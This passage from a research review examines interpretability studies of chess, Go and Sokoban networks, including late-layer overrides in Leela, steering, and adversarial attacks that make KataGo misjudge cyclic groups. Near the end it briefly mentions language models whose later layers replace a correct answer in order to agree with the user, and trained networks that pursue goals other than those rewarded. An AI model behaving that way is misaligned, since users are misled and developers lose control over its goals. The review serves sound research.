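The comparisons matter because the correct move often leads only narrowly at this layer, with a median probability of 39%, so even an irrelevant change sometimes moves it out of first place. The look-ahead weights have a far larger effect. Sandmann and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because information about the 3rd move can also travel by other routes.

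The experiment covers only the 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranks first after layer 13. Among those, whether or not look-ahead is present, removing both weights displaces it in 32.2%, compared with 8.4% for the control. That is about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the whole set, and some of these would have changed anyway. In the other 4,867 puzzles, the correct move had lost its lead before layer 13. Many of those leads may have been luck, since more than a dozen layers each rank some move first and one of them will sometimes be right by chance.

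The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment at the layer where each solution has its highest probability. They could also count how often the earlier layers rank a similar but losing move first, such as a queen sacrifice that doesn't work. If those layers rank unsound sacrifices first nearly as often as sound ones, most of the early "solutions" are guesses.

The value head provides further evidence. Its average estimate of the chance of winning is 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. After the correct move, the estimates are 75.6% and 88.6%. Sandmann and colleagues explain the low first figure by showing that the value head is consistent with the policy. The value of a position should equal the average value after each move, weighted by the probability of playing it:

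V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s after m)

For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the 21.6% that the value head predicts directly. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which has an average probability of 16.9%.

The two outputs agree, but they may share an error. The value head learned from games in which search chose the moves, and search would usually find the win in these positions, so an accurate estimate would be much higher. The last layer therefore does not register the position as won. Applying the logit lens to the value head as well would be useful. A high estimate at layer 12 that falls by the output would be good evidence that the network had detected the win but failed to retain it.

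*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* proposes that Leela recognizes patterns several moves long instead of looking ahead. None of these tests distinguishes the two, because a learned pattern that links the 3rd move to the 1st would depend on the same weights. If Leela does rely on such patterns, the last layers override a move found by pattern recognition rather than by calculation.

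### The shift towards safe moves

In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead. In one of the clearest cases, the solution is a rook sacrifice that wins material. Its probability reaches 88.0% after layer 10 but ends at 12.1%, behind two rook moves that keep the game about level.

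To measure such preferences, Sandmann and colleagues used the same terms of Stockfish 8's formula that served as concepts in the AlphaZero study. They did not fit probes. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how much a term c would change on average if the layer's policy chose the move:

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

The sum runs over all legal moves m. Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability the layer gives to m, and s and s′ are the positions before and after the move. For example, suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 0.10 pawns and 30% to a move that worsens it by 0.20. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.01 pawns.

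On average across 10,000 positions from engine games, Leela's early and middle layers prefer moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11 onwards, the preference shifts towards moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues interpret this shift as a learned prior for safe play, a tendency that is right on average but wrong in puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice.

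But the shift happens in the same layers that raise Leela's rating from 1117 to 2268. A player rated 1100 gives many pointless checks and overlooks the opponent's threats, so anyone who improves from there will make safer moves on average. The measured shift would appear even if the last layers had no special preference for safety and only evaluated each move more accurately.

The high share of forcing solutions among the forgotten puzzles is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the earlier layers favour captures and checks, most of the puzzles they solve will begin with a capture or a check. The forgotten puzzles would then mostly have forcing solutions, regardless of why the later layers choose another move. The steering experiment is better evidence because it changes the preference directly.

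### Steering Leela away from safety

Steering means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the network runs. For each Stockfish term and each layer, the researchers calculated the gradient of the complete network's preference, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations raises that preference fastest. They averaged it over 10,000 positions from engine games and all 64 squares, which gives one direction v of 768 numbers and length 1. They then changed the activations on every square:

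h′ = h + a · L · v

Here L is the average length of the layer's activations and a is the strength, which ranged from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative a reduces the concept's influence on the network.

They tested each setting on the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used. To avoid picking a setting that worked by luck, they chose the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. The best intervention, at layer 13, made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats and raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering with the enemy king's vulnerability or with one's own threats did nearly as well, while king safety helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9%.

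With the strength fixed at −0.5, which adds a vector half as long as a typical activation, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, a separate collection not used to choose the setting.

As a baseline, the researchers steered with 50 random directions, choosing the strength for each in the same way. The safety directions did much better. This shows that the direction matters, but it is only weak evidence that safety does. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space will be nearly unrelated to anything the policy depends on, whereas a gradient is chosen for its effect on the policy. The other Stockfish terms are a better comparison because their directions are gradients too. Several of them also raised the solve rate above the random baseline, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

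### Does "safety" describe what the steering changes?

The steering may just make Leela more willing to play captures, checks and sacrifices. Puzzle solutions usually involve such moves, so this would raise the solve rate even if Leela had avoided them for some reason other than safety.

Sandmann and colleagues measured how well a change in each of 31 Stockfish terms separates captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves from the other candidate moves in a position. Terms that separated a type of move better also tended to work better for steering, with correlations of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the overall solve rate. The researchers then fitted a line to this relation for the 27 terms unrelated to safety. The two kinds of threat and the enemy king's vulnerability lay above the line by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation, so the type of move does not fully explain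 their effect. King safety, the term that best fits the word "safety", lay only slightly above it.

Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles among the 10,000, and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These rates imply that about 450 puzzles were forgotten and about 700 had never been solved. So nearly half of the 519 new solutions, roughly 240, were to puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering evidently does more than stop the last layers from discarding a move. It may strengthen solutions that were present but never ranked first, or it may make attacking moves more likely in general.

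Steering at an early layer supports the idea of an override. Steering layer 2 towards moves that expose the enemy king raised the solve rate to 92.1%, with 186 losses. In the 240 forgotten puzzles this recovered, the correct move's probability changed through the middle layers almost as it does without steering. About three quarters of the gain in log odds arose in the final layer, which now lowered the correct move's probability in only 32% of cases. The early change therefore worked mainly by weakening the final layer's tendency to lower that probability.

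Two more experiments would help show what the steering changes. The first would steer with the gradient of the total probability of captures and checks, which involves no concept of safety. If that worked equally well, there would be little reason to explain the effect in terms of safety. The second would test the steered network on positions where only a quiet defensive move wins or holds the game. The more it fails there, the more its success in puzzles is due to the kind of puzzle. Games between the steered and the normal network would show whether Leela's usual caution is a mistake or, as seems more likely, good judgement with some serious exceptions.

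### Did training teach Leela the wrong move?

Leela's policy was trained to predict the outcome of a search, which may differ from the best move. If search tended to miss these sacrifices, rejecting them would match the network's training target.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to produce the network's training data. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. These settings make the search try every legal move at least once, and the value head usually rates the position after the correct move as winning. In most of the 49 puzzles where the search missed the solution, the value head evaluated that position incorrectly.

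The training target would therefore have been the winning move. On unsolved puzzles, the output of layer 14, the final layer, is further from that target than the reading after layer 13, with an average cross-entropy of 2.22 compared with 1.72. On solved puzzles, the final layer lowers the cross-entropy from 1.03 to 0.52. This contrast is partly built in, because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right. The search figures do not have that problem, and they are good evidence that the training target is not the cause of the errors.

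The remaining explanation is that such positions were too rare in training. These particular ones most likely never occurred. Training a network of limited size to minimise its average error can make its moves better in common positions but worse in unusual ones. Sandmann and colleagues consider the override consistent with this explanation, but they have not tested it, for example by training Leela further on sacrifices.

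In actual play, search corrects most of the failures. The researchers ran the full engine on the forgotten puzzles under different limits on how many positions it could search, once with the normal policy and once with the policy read after layer 13.

| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
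| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The override delays the engine more than it misleads it. When evaluating a single position, the earlier policy solves only 76.7% of the puzzles that the normal policy gets right, so it is not a better choice overall.

### What remains unexplained

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot describe how the network implements its preference for safety. The MLP in the last layer appears to play the main part in reshaping the policy, and its outputs are far larger than those of the MLPs in earlier layers. But the researchers have not identified which of its features lower the probability of a sacrifice, or what information about the position those features respond to. So far, "safety" only describes the direction in which the policy changes.

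Forgotten puzzles also appear in several other Leela networks of different sizes and ages, but the causal experiments covered only one network. All of these networks normalise after each addition, so it is unclear whether the late reversals come from chess, from this design, or from neither. The Stockfish terms also describe only the position one move later, so a sacrifice that leads to mate looks unsafe on that measure even though it wins the game.

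### Skill and depth in a network that imitates people

In Leela, the strongest play appears only in the last layers. Litman found a related link between skill and depth in Maia-3, which relies more on its later layers when it imitates stronger players. The comparison is clean because only the rating changes and all the parameters stay fixed. The network represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned vectors,

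e_k = g · e_weak + (1 − g) · e_strong, where g = (5000 − k)/5000

so raising the rating from 700 to 2500 lowers the share of the "weak" vector from 86% to 50%.

The version that Litman used has 23 million parameters and eight layers of 16 attention heads. Litman collected 500 forks of king and queen for each of four pieces. The average depth of the heads that matter to a fork is

D = Σ (layer × |change|) / Σ |change|

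where the change is the effect of removing one head on the fork's raw score, and the sums run over all 128 heads. Litman calculated this at 19 ratings. The main results come from positions in which the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating.

| Forking piece | Positions | Increase in average depth, rating 700 to 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 layers |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 layers |
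| Rook | 238 | 0.52 layers |
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 layers |

The average depth rose at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces, with most of the rise in the early steps. For knights, it rose by 0.88 layers in total, 0.56 of them between ratings of 700 and 1200, so the effect mainly separates beginners from moderate players.

Growing confidence in the fork can't be the whole explanation. The best alternative to the fork became less probable as the rating rose, yet its average depth increased by 0.22 to 0.29 layers. The logit lens gave a similar result without removing any heads, with forks reaching 75% of their final score later in the network.

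The early heads kept working, and one in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two later heads, L5H2 and L7H12, became four to eight times more important for knight forks and accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. L5H2 seems to connect valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them.

Litman's results on Lichess puzzles do not support the idea that stronger play uses the later layers to calculate further ahead. For each theme, Litman took 350 puzzles and compared the solution's increase in depth with that of the best other move. The solution's increase was larger by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices the difference was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero.

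The result for sacrifices doesn't show that Maia-3's late layers have no effect on their scores. The formula uses absolute changes, so a head that lowers a move's score counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount. A late override like the one proposed for Leela would therefore also increase the average depth. Testing for such an override in Maia-3 would require keeping the sign of each change and checking whether late heads lower the scores of winning sacrifices.

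## How can an explanation be checked when nobody understands the strategy?

A researcher who fits a probe for the bishop pair can look at any position and see whether the probe is right. This check isn't possible for an idea that no player has had, because people can't label positions for it. Methods that don't use labels can find such ideas, but they can also return meaningless directions in the network's activations. A new idea and a meaningless direction are hard to tell apart, because in both cases the researcher sees a set of positions with no obvious common element.

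Lin and colleagues had trouble interpreting some of the features they extracted from the Leela network BT4. They suggest several possible reasons. The network may be opaque at that point, their substitute modules may have introduced errors, the feature may be one piece of a larger structure, or people may not understand the position well enough. Only the last reason would interest a chess player. Language models also struggled to produce reliable interpretations, even when given the board and the squares where a feature was active.

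A check on an explanation has to work even if nobody recognises the idea. Checking whether the move is good is not enough, because a program can play a good move for a different reason from the one given, and a correct explanation can describe why a program makes a mistake.

### Is the stronger player's move right?

Schut and colleagues treated AlphaZero's choice as the right answer at every stage, from fitting the vectors to scoring the grandmasters, so the procedure could not expose its errors. If AlphaZero was wrong about a position, the vector would describe a mistake, the student would learn it, and a grandmaster who avoided it would lose a point.

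AlphaZero's strength makes such errors uncommon, but its rating measures average results over whole games and doesn't rule out errors in individual positions. The concepts also come from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagree, and in some of those the weaker version will be right. Running a search on each position helps, but the search relies on AlphaZero's own evaluations and can repeat their errors.

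Chess offers two better ways to check whether a move is good, though neither shows why the program chose it. The first is an endgame tablebase, which gives the exact result under perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, because programs have worked backwards from all possible checkmates. The published examples from the AlphaZero study have far more pieces, so researchers have to use the second check, a deep search. An engine with a different design should preferably run it, since a longer search by the same program relies on the same value head and may repeat its errors.

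Some mistakes can be found without a stronger player. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compared Leela's evaluations of positions whose true values must be equal, even if nobody knows those values. If Leela evaluates two such positions differently, at least one evaluation is wrong. Each evaluation was a number from −1 to 1, and Leela examined 400 positions to produce it.

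| Change that should not matter | Positions tested | Evaluation differs by more than 0.1 | Differs by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

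Large failures are rare, but they still occurred in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that gives White a chance to mate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program can also be consistently wrong, so passing these tests would not prove that its evaluations are right.

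Researchers could test concept vectors in the same way. Reflecting a position from left to right doesn't affect play if neither side can castle, so a vector for a general strategic idea should favour the same plan in the mirror image. If it doesn't, the vector may depend on one arrangement of pieces, or the network may represent the two versions separately.

### Errors after meaningless changes

Most evidence that superhuman programs make elementary mistakes comes from Go. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested four programs that work like AlphaZero, the strongest of which was KataGo. The researchers added one or two stones to positions from real games and looked for cases where a program then chose a losing move.

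The added stones had to be meaningless, which meant that they changed the player's chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. To judge this, the researchers needed an examiner, and they used KataGo itself with 800 simulations per move. Since the examiner could also go wrong on the altered board, they gave it a hint in the form of a*, the best move before the change:

V = max(V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after a*))

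Here s′ is the altered position and V is the chance that the player to move wins. If the examiner first puts the player's chance of winning at 40%, but puts the opponent's at only 10% after a*, the player's corrected value is 90%.

An attack succeeded if it found a change, anywhere in a game, that led the program to play a move that lost at least 50 percentage points. With two added stones, attacks on KataGo's network alone succeeded in all 19 games from AlphaGo Zero's self-play. When KataGo used 50 simulations per move, they succeeded in 68% of the games. (The abstract gives 58%, but in the detailed results that is the figure for wrong evaluations, not wrong moves.) Each game had about 600,000 possible altered positions on average, so these errors can be very rare and still turn up in most games.

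Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. With the right move as a hint, they recognised every losing move by a bare network, but only 70% of those by programs that searched. The networks erred partly because they relied too heavily on the most recent move, which in these positions was an added stone. When the researchers averaged KataGo's policy over two versions of the position with different last moves, the success rate against the bare network fell from 100% to 89%.

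Lan and colleagues could not guide a game towards these positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presents a program that can exploit such a weakness in real games. The program gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, KataGo fails to recognise that the group is in danger, and the program captures it. This "cyclic" attack can work even when KataGo examines 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer.

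The weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each. For the first, KataGo's developers had added cyclic positions to its training, but a new version of the attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits per move. The second defence alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. At 512 visits per move, well above what superhuman play requires, the resulting network lost 81% of its games to an attacker trained with less than 5% of its compute. The third defence, replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, did not help either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about cyclic groups.

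In Go, searching ten million positions did not correct the network's misjudgement, and several separately trained programs share the same weakness. So neither a large search nor agreement between such programs proves that a move is right. The Go results do not establish that chess programs have an equally exploitable weakness.

### Does the explanation give the network's reason?

Causal intervention can show that the network uses the information a probe has found. If an intervention only makes play worse, it is weak evidence about what the altered activations mean, since many kinds of damage do that. The evidence is much stronger if researchers predict which different move the network will choose, and it then chooses that move.

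Teaching another network can filter out a vector that fits a single search tree by accident. But the student network can also learn its teacher's mistakes, and it may improve simply because the positions are instructive, as the results on random positions suggested.

Teaching people is the only check that shows whether they have learned anything from the program. It does not show that they understand the program's reason for a move, since a grandmaster may choose the same move for a different reason. If people fail to learn a concept, it may be meaningless, too hard for them, or badly taught.

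An explanation should also predict something about positions that were not used to form it. Lin and colleagues' rules for individual features make such predictions. For a feature that marks squares an opposing rook defends along its row, the rule held in 99.3% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 23.8% of the cases the rule covers. Such a gap suggests that the rule is too broad and that the feature responds only to a special case. The test is demanding, but it requires a rule that people can write down, so it cannot confirm that a feature represents an idea people do not have.

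A vector can be used to make numerical predictions even if nobody can describe its concept. Schut and colleagues tested vectors for labelled concepts at layer 19 on new positions. The inequalities held in an average of 99% of cases for piece presence, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for the terms of Stockfish's formula. They could not test the discovered concepts in the same way, because they had selected the prototypes by requiring the inequalities to hold. Testing those concepts would require an independent way to decide where each one applies.

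Finding the same concept in another network can rule out an accident of one training run. Researchers cannot reuse one network's vector in another, because activation number 500 in one has no particular relation to number 500 in the other. They would have to find the concept again in the second network and check whether both vectors pick out the same positions. Even then, both networks might have learned the same error.

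The main chess studies have used different combinations of these checks:

| Study | Standard for the right move | Intervention | Teaching | New positions | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Not needed | None | None | Probes | Second training run; older Leela networks |
| Schut and colleagues | AlphaZero's search | Known concepts only | Student network; four grandmasters | Student's and players' tests | None |
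| Jenner and colleagues | Puzzle solutions | Patching, ablation | None | Probes | One position in BT4 |
| Cruz | Puzzle solutions | Patching, ablation | None | Probes | None |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Puzzle solutions; Leela's search | Patching, ablation, steering | None | Probes; steering | Forgotten puzzles, but not the causal tests |
| Lin and colleagues | Known mates and puzzles | Removing and copying features | None | Rules for some features | None |

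The best causal evidence comes from studies of moves and ideas that people already understand. Nobody has yet applied all of these checks to a concept that people lack.

### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

Researchers have gone further with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. This research usually uses a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one step of the game to the next. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. It was trained without a search procedure or an explicit model of what its actions would do.

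In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent's plans square by square. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. Each layer has 32 activations per square, so a probe needs only 5 × 32 = 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that took the board itself as input. Together, their predictions look like a map with arrows from the boxes to the targets.

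The arrows also change as a plan should. In some levels, the network first marked a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the arrows became better predictions of what it would eventually do.

For the causal test, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then edited the plan by adding a probe's vector to the activations on a square:

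g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the list of 32 activations, and w_k is the probe's vector for answer k. Each edit added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar length, on 200 levels of each type.

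| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way: probe / random | Agent pushes a box the long way: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The results for boxes in layer 3 are the most convincing, because an arbitrary disturbance rarely makes the agent push a box along a particular detour. In the walking test, almost any disturbance on the short route may be enough to divert the agent. Random vectors in layer 3 succeeded in an average of 27.8% of the walking levels over five sets, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels.

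*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the plan can be read without a probe. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. Of these channels, 59 store future movements. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that the box or agent will move right from that square.

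When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers say the probes scored lower because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

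They could then see in the network's weights how it builds a plan. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker, and both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections responsible. The researchers also predicted that strengthening the path-extending weights would help the network with longer routes. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks, which no look-ahead study in chess has matched.

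### Has anyone rewritten a plan in chess?

Nobody has published an equivalent experiment on Leela, in which researchers write a chosen future move into the network and the network then plays the move that prepares for it. Jenner told Filan that his team had no such result.

Lin and colleagues came closest when they activated the "defended by a rook" feature on h7, where White's queen could give mate. As expected, BT4 became much less likely to play the mating move. Several later features for an attack on h7 switched off, and one for a mating square fell by 31.5%. The prediction was specific and correct, but it concerned one position, and the edit changed a fact about the current board rather than a future move. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela into finding winning moves, but they did this by shifting a general preference rather than editing a line of play.

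Sokoban makes the task easier because what happens to a square depends only on its neighbours, there is no opponent, and every movement goes in one of four directions. One arrow per square is therefore almost a complete plan. In chess, a piece can cross the board in one move, the right continuation depends on the reply, and a square can matter in several lines at once for different reasons. Jenner and colleagues first thought of probing for future board positions, but it was unclear what to look for because Leela might represent only the most likely future position, the probabilities of several, or a separate one for each possible first move.

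The Sokoban network also keeps its activations from step to step, which gives it time to revise its plan. Researchers can edit the plan and watch what the network does with it over an entire level. Leela computes each move in one pass, so researchers can observe less between the edit and the result. Bush and colleagues therefore describe the chess work as evidence of look-ahead, not of a broader ability to plan.

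### What do the chess results imply for interpretability?

Schut and colleagues argue that most interpretability research tries to explain machines using concepts people already have, and that people would benefit more from learning the concepts that only machines use. In medicine, for example, doctors might learn the reasoning behind a system's more accurate diagnoses. Lin and colleagues similarly see label-free features as a way to find strategies that differ from human intuition.

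Schut and colleagues chose chess because people have studied it for centuries, ratings measure skill, and answers are much easier to verify than at the frontier of science or medicine. Those advantages make chess a good place to develop a method, but they also make it a poor guide to how well the method will work elsewhere. A researcher who doubts a chess concept can run another engine on the position within minutes. A doctor who doubts a new diagnostic concept may have to wait years for patients' outcomes. Teaching the concept to a second network would only show that the second network can copy the first.

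Jenner told Filan that the signs of look-ahead in Leela are unusually clean because chess is such a simple domain, and that planning in a language model might look quite different.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. They point to studies of language models in which the correct answer can be read at an intermediate layer, but later layers replace it because the model has seen false examples or tends to agree with the user. If this is the same phenomenon, a wrong answer does not prove that a model is unable to give the right one.

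Researchers also disagree about what learned planning means for AI safety. One long-standing worry is that training could produce a network that searches for ways to reach its own goal, which might differ from the one its developers rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues regard their Sokoban network as a harmless example. Training penalised every step, but the values in the network's plans do not record route length. The network usually prefers short routes only because they connect to the target sooner.

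Jenner doubts that Leela is an example of this kind. Speaking only for himself in a post with colleagues, he writes that any search inside Leela is probably specific to chess and full of rules of thumb, with no separate representation of the goal that could be swapped for another. He calls the results interesting scientifically but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He had hoped to learn how to understand complex algorithms at a high level, and had assumed that finding evidence of search would require understanding the network. But it was "surprisingly easy" to find decent evidence of look-ahead while learning little about how Leela does it. He doubts that such a vague understanding would directly help safety, since probes might locate the relevant parts of a network more easily.
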